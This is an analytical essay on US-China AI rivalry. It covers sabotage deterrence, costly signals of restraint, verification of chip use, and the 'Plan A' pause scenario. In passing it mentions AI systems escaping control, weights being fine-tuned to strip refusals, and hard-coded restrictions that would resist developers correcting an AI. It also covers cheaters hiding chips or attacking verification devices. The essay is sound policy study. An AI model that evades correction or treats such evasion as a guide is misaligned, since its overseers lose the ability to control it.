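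Under a 30 per cent rule, any six of 20 members could halt the system, so China or the United States would need only five allies to do it. The system would therefore be hard to keep running, which may suit someone who thinks most advanced AI research is too dangerous to allow. But a shutdown would stop the pooled machines and leave hidden ones running, so a state with secret chips would gain most from calling one. By the proposal's own figures, better algorithms and techniques let the same hardware do about ten times as much each year, so after a year 1,000 hidden chips would do as much as 10,000 do today.

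Attacks by single states remain the weakest part of the proposal. The organisation would start with existing training centres, most of which are in the United States and China, so the last resort would still be a strike on a nuclear power's territory. The strike would be less provocative if the host state had consented in advance and the surrounding area were empty, but few governments would rely on that in a crisis.

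Setting up this system would also involve coercion. France, Britain and the European Union would form an open coalition, announce in deliberately ambiguous terms when they might intervene against dangerous projects elsewhere, and use the resulting pressure to bring others in. Few people in Washington would believe a French threat to bomb an American data centre. A Dutch refusal to supply chipmaking machines would be easier to believe, but it would also do Europe serious harm.

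The design would create a single checkpoint for approval, but many states would share the force behind it. Great powers might accept this more readily than an authority with an army. They would still have to move their most valuable computers into shared sites before knowing whether the switches would work.

### The incidents and talks of 2026

Abecassis asked in 2025 why, if states had such strong reasons to stop one another, nobody could see threats or sabotage against AI beyond export controls. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet said publicly what kind of AI research would lead it to attack. Supporters of MAIM can reply that the American lead is still too small to frighten Beijing, and that covert sabotage would not make the news. Mazarr's simpler explanation is that neither government thinks an abrupt and decisive advantage is close.

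Iran's bombing of Amazon's data centres is weak evidence about whether China would sabotage American AI in peacetime. Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, had no rival superintelligence project to stop, and did not hit American soil.

The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September fits the theory somewhat better, because rivals who threaten each other need a way to explain what happened and what they will not tolerate. It fits Mazarr's approach equally well, since he expected AI to cause a series of separate dangers, such as systems escaping control or helping terrorists, and thought the two countries could cooperate on some. Under MAIM, a rival's loss of control is a reason for sabotage, so an incident at an American laboratory should lead to Chinese threats. In public, at least, the two governments have opened a line of communication instead.

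The dispute over chips and rare earths is the closest real-world parallel to mutual threats of sabotage. Each country can disrupt industries the other depends on, and this quickly led to the truce of 2025, though it set no limits on AI.

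## How a state could show that it will not abuse a lead

Governments would use threats of sabotage to stop a rival from getting far ahead in AI. A state that expects to get ahead anyway could try to persuade its rivals that it would leave them alone. If they believed it, they would have less reason to attack, and less reason to fear that a checkpoint it founded was a trap. But they would find it hard to believe, because a government planning to dominate everyone would give the same assurances.

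### Why words alone do not reassure

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. If Washington tells Beijing that it will never use AI to threaten China, Beijing learns very little, because a peaceful American government and an aggressive one would both say this to avoid a Chinese attack while their lead is still growing.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states get past this problem, most fully in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his model, a trustworthy government prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would exploit the other side's cooperation. Each government knows its own kind but has to guess the other's. It cooperates if it thinks the other is probably trustworthy, and how sure it needs to be depends on what it would lose if it were wrong.

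A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intent because a state with the opposite intent would not be willing to do it. If the act requires too little sacrifice, an untrustworthy government will do it too, and other states learn nothing from it. If it requires too much, even a trustworthy government will refuse. The best signal is for a state to give up something that an aggressor needs much more than a defender does.

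Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units that specialised in crossing rivers under attack. The Soviet army would have needed those units to invade West Germany, but not to defend its own country. Many Westerners who had dismissed Gorbachev's speeches as propaganda took the withdrawal seriously.

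AI has no obvious equivalent of a river-crossing unit, since the chips that would run a cyberattack can also run a hospital's software. Early good behavior is also weak evidence, because an untrustworthy government may behave well while the stakes are small and cheat once they are large. An early test exposes such a government only if it would rather cheat at once than wait, and a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage has a strong reason to wait.

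### Four ways to pay

In 2021 the political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals by when a state pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Effect of its later behaviour | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, and would lose votes and allies by doing so |
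| Sunk costs | Now | None | A government halts its largest training run for three months and never gets the time back |
| Installment costs | Later | None | A government commits itself to paying every year for a safety institute that its rivals can use |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers the cost by keeping its word | A government moves chips to a neutral country, which would seize them if it broke its word |

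Quek was writing about threats as well as reassurance. His example of a reducible cost is a state that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive now but save lives if it goes to war. In Patell and Guest's version, the state instead recovers its costs by staying peaceful.

The paper also models each kind of signal as a small game. A leading state sends its signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. In these games, sunk costs and installment costs don't help the rival tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one. In the earlier worked example, war is worth 3 to the leader, peace 7 and total dominance 10. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 4 to have peace instead of war. An aggressive one, which wants peace only until it can dominate, would accept a loss of up to 7, so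 it will match any signal of this kind that a restrained government is willing to send.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work, though they don't reveal whether a government is aggressive either. If the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, an aggressive government will make the promise and keep it, just as a restrained one would, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. But it is still hard to find a penalty that large.

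The one exception is an aggressive government so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once. It might refuse to tie its hands and so reveal its intentions, but its rival would then face a government ready to fight.

Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that a state's fear of damage to its reputation can make its assurances credible. They also think that a country that could become rich and admired would lose something by ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this loss would be enough by itself.

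### Bigger gains and different leaders

A decisive lead creates two further difficulties, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that a cost that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has already won. Suppose the United States put $300 billion at stake, about 1 per cent of its yearly output. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, the stake would be 0.1 per cent of output, and the gains from dominance would have grown too.

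The type shift problem, raised earlier, is that a promise may outlast the leaders or the intentions behind it. No official has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival cannot tell from anyone's record how they would use it, and a cautious rival will assume the worst.

Patell and Guest express this as a condition. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has its advantage. Let c be what the rival loses by going to war, and V what it loses if the leader exploits the advantage, both compared with an undisturbed peace. Even after a signal that would otherwise have reassured it completely, the rival holds back only if

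p ≤ c / V

In the worked example, if the leader concedes all of this year's prize, an undisturbed peace is worth 3.7 to the rival. War is worth 3, and peace followed by exploitation is worth 1. So c is 0.7, V is 2.7 and the limit is about 0.26, which is the same threshold for war as before.

### How much reassurance would be enough

That limit applies to a rival that is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance, the risk of abuse is 0.5 times the chance that the leader would abuse the advantage. To keep that risk below 0.26, reassurance only has to bring the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would abuse the advantage below about 0.52.

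| Chance the rival gives to a decisive lead | Estimate of abuse below which it keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 25% | any |

This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the hardest one. If a rival initially puts the chance of abuse at 65 per cent, that estimate needs to fall by only a fifth. Three modest measures would be enough if each lowered it by a tenth, since 0.65 × 0.9³ is about 0.47. But their combined effect may be smaller, because a government that distrusts one American promise will probably distrust the others for the same reasons.

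The type shift problem can use up the margin quickly. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government is already aggressive, and a 30 per cent chance that a restrained one would become aggressive once it had the advantage. The combined chance of abuse is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent, just inside the limit. If Beijing raises the second estimate to 35 per cent, the combined chance is about 55 per cent and a strike looks better to Beijing than peace.

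These thresholds assume a leader that concedes the whole of this year's prize. A leader that conceded less would have to lower the rival's estimate further, unless war was so destructive that nobody would choose it, as a nuclear war probably would be. Reassurance is also easier if the rival expects to catch up within a few years, because the reassurance then has to last only that long.

### Taking the option away

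The most convincing assurance would be a foreclosure guarantee, a step by which a state makes a feared action impossible or very hard rather than just promising not to take it. This would avoid both the power shift and the type shift problems, because the action would stay impossible or very hard however much a future leader stood to gain from it or wanted it.

A state could show that it will not abuse a lead in AI by building systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It could also build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when the government that owns them gives the order. Leaving abilities out takes deliberate work, because they tend to appear as a system becomes generally more capable. Making systems refuse is no easier, because people keep finding ways around the limits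 developers set.

Beijing would also have to check the guarantee. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can remove its refusals with a little further training. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the copy in use, not just the one they were shown. They would also need to rule out a secret system elsewhere, which might mean tracking most of the large clusters of chips in the United States.

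A state could get around a ban on using AI to design weapons even if its AI obeyed the ban perfectly. The AI might invent a material or a manufacturing method that human engineers then use in weapons. Forbidding all such research would mean giving up many of the benefits of AI.

An AI could also help build its successor without passing on the restriction. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may only help build systems with the same guarantee. They say this would be technically very difficult and possibly dangerous, because developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles permanently.

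A more modest measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. The US government could require this of American developers and make the wording hard to change. Patell and Guest think this would signal some intent, even if officials could get around it fairly easily.

The wording would be hard to agree on. Patell and Guest cite the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 as an American pledge to respect sovereignty. In it, the United States also acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. A rule requiring an AI to respect sovereignty would have to specify whether the AI could help defend Taiwan, and Washington and Beijing would give opposite answers.

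Chips could also enforce some limits. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that restrict what a chip will compute, but their developers say the technology may need several more years. Such chips might block certain weapons work but still allow general research that later leads to weapons.

### Who may give the orders

The United States could also make it harder for a few people to misuse a lead. A president could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty and using force sparingly. This is easy to do, but the type shift problem affects it more than the other measures, because officials leave and nobody knows how they would act with much more power.

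Written rules last longer than appointments. The government could limit access to models that lack the usual safeguards, record every time someone removed those safeguards, and publish the process for changing a model's specification. Many of the weapons that would worry Beijing most would probably belong to Special Access Programs, which the Pentagon uses for its most secret projects. For some of these programs, the defence secretary can restrict information to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending that power for weapons that AI helped to invent.

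Congress could require presidents to get its approval before any first strike. Under present law, presidents often begin limited attacks without that approval, then report to Congress within 48 hours. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

A new law would need careful wording to cover AI-enabled attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Covert attacks are another gap. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about them in advance, but can limit notice to eight leaders of Congress and keep renewing that limit.

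Such a law would bind later presidents, so it partly answers the type shift problem. But Congress can repeal laws, and a government with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking one. Congress may also not reassure Beijing, since members of both parties have often pressed presidents to be tougher on China. New rules for AI weapons might also convince Beijing that the weapons were close.

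### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three stronger mechanisms, which they call speculative and well outside what American officials would consider today.

With escrow, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise not to abuse its lead. Money works badly because if the third party returned it after, say, ten years, an aggressive government could wait until then. Chips might work better because the United States could keep them indefinitely in a country it did not control and still use them remotely for ordinary work. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked another country. A state with a decisive advantage might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

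The size of the deposit is a harder problem. Few American politicians would send a large part of the country's compute abroad, and a small part might not deter an aggressor. Chips hold their importance better than cash in a world that runs on AI, though the government could build more at home.

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described active shields, which are weapons that can only be used to defend. For example, a missile might stay locked until its sensors confirmed an enemy attack. American nuclear weapons already carry locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming them, but the government can open those locks.

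The United States would have to show that the shields worked, that they made up most of its arsenal and that it was not building ordinary weapons elsewhere. The shields would also have to stay locked if their owner faked an attack and unlock if an enemy tried to hide a real one. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that shuts down over Chinese territory, would be easier to verify because the missile only has to detect its location.

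Under automatic degradation, a state that struck first would lose some of its military or AI capability without anyone having to decide to punish it. A detected attack might cut the power to the attacker's military data centres or lock its AI systems for some years. But an enemy could disable an innocent country by forging evidence of an attack, so the more severe the penalty, the less willing any government would be to install the system.

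Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it, so no ally of Iran could block the sanctions with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The sanctions were designed to return automatically, but they still depended on other states to enforce them.

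| Measure | If the gains from abuse become enormous | If leaders or their aims change |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Fails, because breaking it costs too little | Fails, because a successor may not care |
| Pause or other sunk cost | Fails, because an aggressor would pay it too | Fails, because the cost is already in the past |
| Restrained officials | Little help | Fails when they leave or change |
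| Laws on the use of force | Weak | Helps until someone repeals or evades them |
| Escrow | Works only if the deposit grows with the gains | Works while the deposit stays out of reach |
| Automatic degradation | Works if the penalty is crippling | Works unless someone builds unrestricted replacements |
| Active shields | Work if they make up most of the arsenal | Work unless someone builds unrestricted replacements |
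| Foreclosure guarantee on AI systems | Works | Works if every later system carries it |

Only the last three could pass both tests, and nobody can yet build and verify any of them. Anything Washington could do now would have to rely on its rivals' doubts about whether a decisive lead is possible.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr shares those doubts and expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so he does not look for a mechanism that could restrain an all-powerful state. Under his plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use new capabilities carefully, to avoid seeming to subjugate others.

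He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so the rest of his plan is meant to work without trust. Washington would invest in intelligence on how fast Chinese AI was advancing in each field and on where attacks came from. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make American society as a whole harder to disable, through stronger cybersecurity, better protection for infrastructure and practice in running essential services during a disruption. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation.

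In the worked example, this strategy lowers the rival's estimate that a decisive lead will happen more than its estimate that the lead would be abused. If Beijing's estimate of the chance of a decisive lead fell from 50 to 25 per cent, it would have no reason to strike, whatever it thought of American intentions. But American resilience does little to calm China. Beijing would feel safer if China were more resilient, so Washington would have to welcome a China better able to withstand American AI, and few American officials talk that way.

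An American promise not to attack Chinese AI might reassure Beijing more than a general promise of goodwill, because China could keep trying to catch up. The promise also addresses the RAND finding that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be the more likely attacker. Mazarr's advice to stay even is the weak point, because if both governments refuse to fall behind, each will speed up whenever the other does and call it defensive.

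### What the two sides have signalled so far

China has heard many American statements about winning in AI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump wrote in the introduction that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he answered calls for a slowdown with his slogan about winning AI. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he said he was proud that the United States led the world in superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

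These statements are not binding, but they are more informative than a promise of restraint. Both peaceful and aggressive governments have reason to promise restraint, whereas a government anxious to calm its rival would avoid talking about dominance. A careful analyst in Beijing would consider that Trump was also speaking to American voters, and that he has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China under licence, which a government that put dominance above all else would be unlikely to do.

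The companies' pauses look more like costly signals. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic then postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the delay is at least six weeks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's competitors also wait, the delay gives up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead, but they have not promised to.

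Beijing has reasons to discount both pauses. They show that the companies fear losing control of their own systems, but they are weak evidence of how the American government would use a system it could control. Anthropic is also using the time to make its models harder to steal, which is sensible, but a country preparing to keep a monopoly would do the same.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. He thinks a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants to keep restricting chip sales to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety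 could look like from Beijing's side if Washington also restricted China's access to the most powerful chips.

Kydd's theory predicts the Chinese reaction, though the reaction is also partly propaganda, and Beijing would find it convenient to call any American caution a trick. The pause sets the United States back a few weeks, while the chip controls that come with it do China much more harm, so together they are a poor signal of goodwill.

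Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further and proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Patell and Guest's result on sunk costs suggests that an aggressive government might also pay for a pause to avoid a war. But a long pause would shrink the lead that China fears, and after six months there might be no lead left to abuse. It would be hard to persuade officials in Washington to accept this, because they would then have to worry about a Chinese lead.

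OpenAI has proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. If everyone observed these limits, those who are behind would have time to catch up, so the limits could reassure China more than a pledge would. For now they are one company's proposal, and China has no way to check whether developers observe them. OpenAI has also published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could learn from the figures.

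China has signaled mostly through statements. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He made the same point in Shenzhen, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In reply to the calls for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry said that everyone should promote "open and inclusive" AI development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

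An American official would find little to rely on in a Chinese call for human control of AI. China can make one without giving anything up, and a country whose leaders fully controlled a superintelligence could still use it to dominate others. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

Chinese companies give away many of their models, which looks like a bigger sacrifice because anyone can copy them. But Mazarr notes that Chinese experts think open models will win China influence around the world, so an ambitious government would release them too.

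The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this in a television interview, but neither government put it in a written statement. A public text would have constrained both leaders a little, because others could have quoted it against them. Without one, each side can later say that it understood the agreement differently.

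### Does reassurance reward an adversary?

Many Americans would object to any concession to the Chinese government. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would benefit America itself, because a preventive war would be terrible even if the United States won it. They note that at some points in the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

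The worked example shows when a purely selfish leader would agree to give up the option of abusing its lead. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If it gives up that option, and this removes the danger of war, it gets 7. If it keeps the option and nobody attacks, it can expect 8.5, halfway between 7 and 10. If the rival attacks, it gets 3. The leader does better by keeping the option only if the chance of an attack is below about 27 per cent. If the war were nuclear and left the leader with −20, a loss of twice the whole prize, the limit would fall to about 5 per cent.

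A leading state that thinks an attack is much less likely than that has a selfish reason to keep its options open. Mazarr and the other RAND researchers who consider war improbable therefore make large sacrifices for the sake of reassurance look less necessary, though measures that require little sacrifice would still be worth taking.

Rivals might also learn from reassurance that threats work. If China got an American promise by hinting at war, it could hint again and ask for more. Patell and Guest leave this as an open question, and suggest concentrating on mechanisms that can protect sovereignty but do little else. That would help limit the demands, but the two governments would still disagree about Taiwan.

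Some supporters of an American lead object to the concession itself, because a credible promise to respect China's sovereignty would mean giving up the use of AI to bring down its government. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", while Chinese leaders regard the Soviet collapse that year as the fate they must avoid. Someone who thinks that ending authoritarian rule is worth a serious risk of war will reject the bargain, however credible the signals.

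Restraint would also be easier to accept if it were mutual. Patell and Guest discuss only American promises, but leave open whether several countries could make stronger commitments together. An American who feared a Chinese lead would want the same assurances from Beijing. Some of these would be harder for China to give, because it has no independent legislature to restrain its leader and no free press to expose a broken promise. Its assurances would therefore have to rest even more on things that foreigners can inspect.

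## The order of steps, and what each side could verify

If the United States and China can trust only the assurances that their own inspectors can check, they would have to approach a checkpoint in steps, and either government might stop after any one of them. A path is safe if, at every stage, neither side would do better by leaving the agreement or attacking the other. A plan with an excellent final stage can still fail if an earlier stage gives one government a reason to cheat or strike.

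### Testing a single stage

The earlier worked example shows how strict this test is. Holding the whole prize is worth 10, an even split 5, war 3 and living under a dominant rival 0. Suppose an agreement gives each state an even split, and one of them considers a secret breakout. Let q be the chance that its rival notices and reacts in time, which leads to war. Cheating is then worth

10(1 − q) + 3q

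This is less than 5 only if q is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

The other state has to decide whether to keep waiting. If y is the chance that its rival has a hidden project that will succeed, waiting is worth 5(1 − y). War is worth 3, which is more than waiting if y is above 40 per cent.

A more destructive war makes the test easier to pass. If war were worth only 1 to each side, q would need to be above 56 per cent, and a suspicious state would wait until y passed 80 per cent. But a cheater may doubt that its rival would go to war over a hidden data centre. If it expects sanctions that leave it with 4, cheating is the better choice unless q is above 83 per cent.

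An agreement can also pass the test one year and fail it a few years later, because q depends on how fast a cheater could win compared with how fast its rival could notice and respond, and AI progress changes both.

### Too little openness and too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, although both would save money, because of the monitoring an agreement requires. Each side needs to see enough of the other's arsenal to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. If the least inspection that would catch cheating leaves the inspected state vulnerable, no agreement will work, however much both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

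Saddam Hussein had some reason to see the UN inspectors as spies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. In December 1998, American and British aircraft had bombed some of the organisations that protected him. Khrushchev also called it espionage when President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. The flights would have shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than Washington feared.

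Arms control worked better where checking revealed little that the other side could use. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which each side could count with its own satellites. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both sides then added more warheads. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, which taught them little about how to attack the other country.

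Too little openness is also dangerous. In Fearon's model, one state grows stronger whatever it does. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, instead lets that state choose whether to arm. If its rival can see the choice, peace holds, because the state won't begin a build-up large enough to provoke a preventive war. If the state can hide its build-up, it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence that the state is arming.

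They also find that the better preventive attacks work, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming, because an attacker that expects an easy success will act on weaker suspicion. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

Even a clean inspection may not be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Washington has a hidden project that would succeed, and inspectors would find such a project 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists is still

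0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3)

or about 48 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent limit, so Beijing would strike. If the inspectors would find a hidden project 80 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 32 per cent, and Beijing would wait.

Declaring the largest AI data centres would give an attacker little new information, because satellites can already see them. What the chips are doing is more sensitive, since it could include military work and trade secrets. Inspectors would need a way to learn whether a training run breaks the limit without learning anything else about it.

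### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start by counting the chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same group's proposals, say that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

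Inspectors could use electricity consumption as a separate check. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A thousand of them use about as much power as a modest factory, so they would be easy to hide. A million would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so inspectors would need to keep revising the power levels they look for.

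Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes installing special-purpose verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. For example, the devices could keep a coded fingerprint of the work the chips do. Inspectors would later pick pieces of that work at random, and the trusted centre would rerun them and report only whether the fingerprints matched the operator's account, so neither government would see the other's code.

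Inspectors could check a data centre by rerunning a random sample of its work. If 1 per cent of the work broke the rules and they reran 300 pieces, the chance of finding no violation would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But this holds only if the devices record all the work, and a government that wanted to cheat would attack the devices first.

The Oxford report concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, without speculative technology. Alexander says the monitoring technology is one to two years away, though he has recommended grants to organisations developing it and so has some stake in its success. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres. None of these estimates has been tested against a government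 trying to cheat.

### What they could miss

Chips that inspectors miss matter more as the world's total grows, because the same percentage error leaves more of them uncounted. Missing 1.5 per cent would leave out 150,000 if the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, and 3 million if it had 200 million, roughly what the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. A government that wants a reliable count therefore has a reason to start early.

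A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *additional research for plan a*, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. Under the assumptions used earlier for 1,000 hidden chips, that much hardware could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. A ban on all large training runs would therefore be hard to enforce unless inspectors found nearly every chip.

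A hidden project is less threatening if legal projects are far ahead of it. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research uses about 100 million. To win, the covert project would have to make far better use of its chips, which depends on algorithms. Algorithms can't be counted the way chips can. Researchers can carry a good idea in their heads, and a project that publishes nothing can still use what everyone else publishes.

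Stolen models are also hard to track, because copying a model leaves the original in place and no inspector can prove that no copy exists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI Futures Project co-author, suggested in 2024 limiting how much data can leave a data centre. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them over the network. This would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or help with a model stolen before the limit took effect.

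The United States and China would probably also want to keep their military and intelligence data centres closed to inspection. If they did, each would have to guess what the other was doing where a breakout would be most likely.

### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to put the steps in order is "Plan A", from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group presents the plan mainly as a recommendation and does not expect governments to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI research would have become fully automated, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

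hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, gives the order of steps. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure. All new training runs then stop for a while, though companies may keep running the models they have. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency, in which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The countries also make AI progress reversible, so that they can stop it again if something goes wrong.

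Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check what those companies were doing. Rodriguez and Cox stress that there would be no single global regulator, so the United States would not have to ask a foreign official to approve its laboratories' work. But the consortium of countries behind the deal would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use. It would act much like a checkpoint there, and the fight over votes that ended the Baruch Plan could easily recur.

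To enforce the deal, the United States and China would each put their compute where the other could destroy it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes this arrangement, named mutually assured compute destruction in the plan. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

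The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but here the two governments would agree in advance on where the targets are and what would justify an attack. Coe and Vaynman treat exposure to attack as an obstacle to agreement, whereas under Plan A both states accept it to make their promises believable.

The early steps pass the test fairly easily, since declaring large data centres reveals little. The training pause is riskier. The longer it lasts, hardlyworking1 notes, the greater the chance that someone secretly builds superintelligence. Publishing algorithms is even riskier for the side that is ahead, because it cannot take them back if the deal collapses.

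The two sides would also disagree about how many chips each should move at each stage. By Forethought's account, the United States would have about 80 per cent of the world's compute before the deal and China 8 per cent. If both moved equal numbers of chips at each stage, China would finish when the United States had moved only a tenth of its stock. If both moved equal shares, the United States would expose ten chips for every Chinese one. Washington would therefore prefer equal numbers and Beijing equal shares.

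American policy is also moving the other way. After the Shenzhen summit, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The dry tinder objection

Forethought supports the basic logic of Plan A but thinks its pause could make a later breakout much worse. It compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire. If the fire got in, it would spread far faster than it would have otherwise.

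The wood is compute. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but keeps adding hardware, which grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then speed up as follows:

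| Year | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours |

Because companies must publish their algorithms, a country that broke the deal could also put all the banned algorithms to use at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips to try would grow during the 2030s.

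The chance of catching a cheater in time, q, would therefore fall as the agreement went on. Inspectors who needed three days to confirm a violation and respond would have plenty of time in 2033 but would be far too late in 2040. Knowing that its rival could move this quickly, each government would also be tempted to move first.

Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence is a partial answer, because even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need time to build weapons. But by 2040 the scenario's countries have many robots and automated factories, which would shorten the time between a breakthrough and its military use. Forethought also worries that a cheater could disrupt its rival's military operations while using troops to protect its own data centres.

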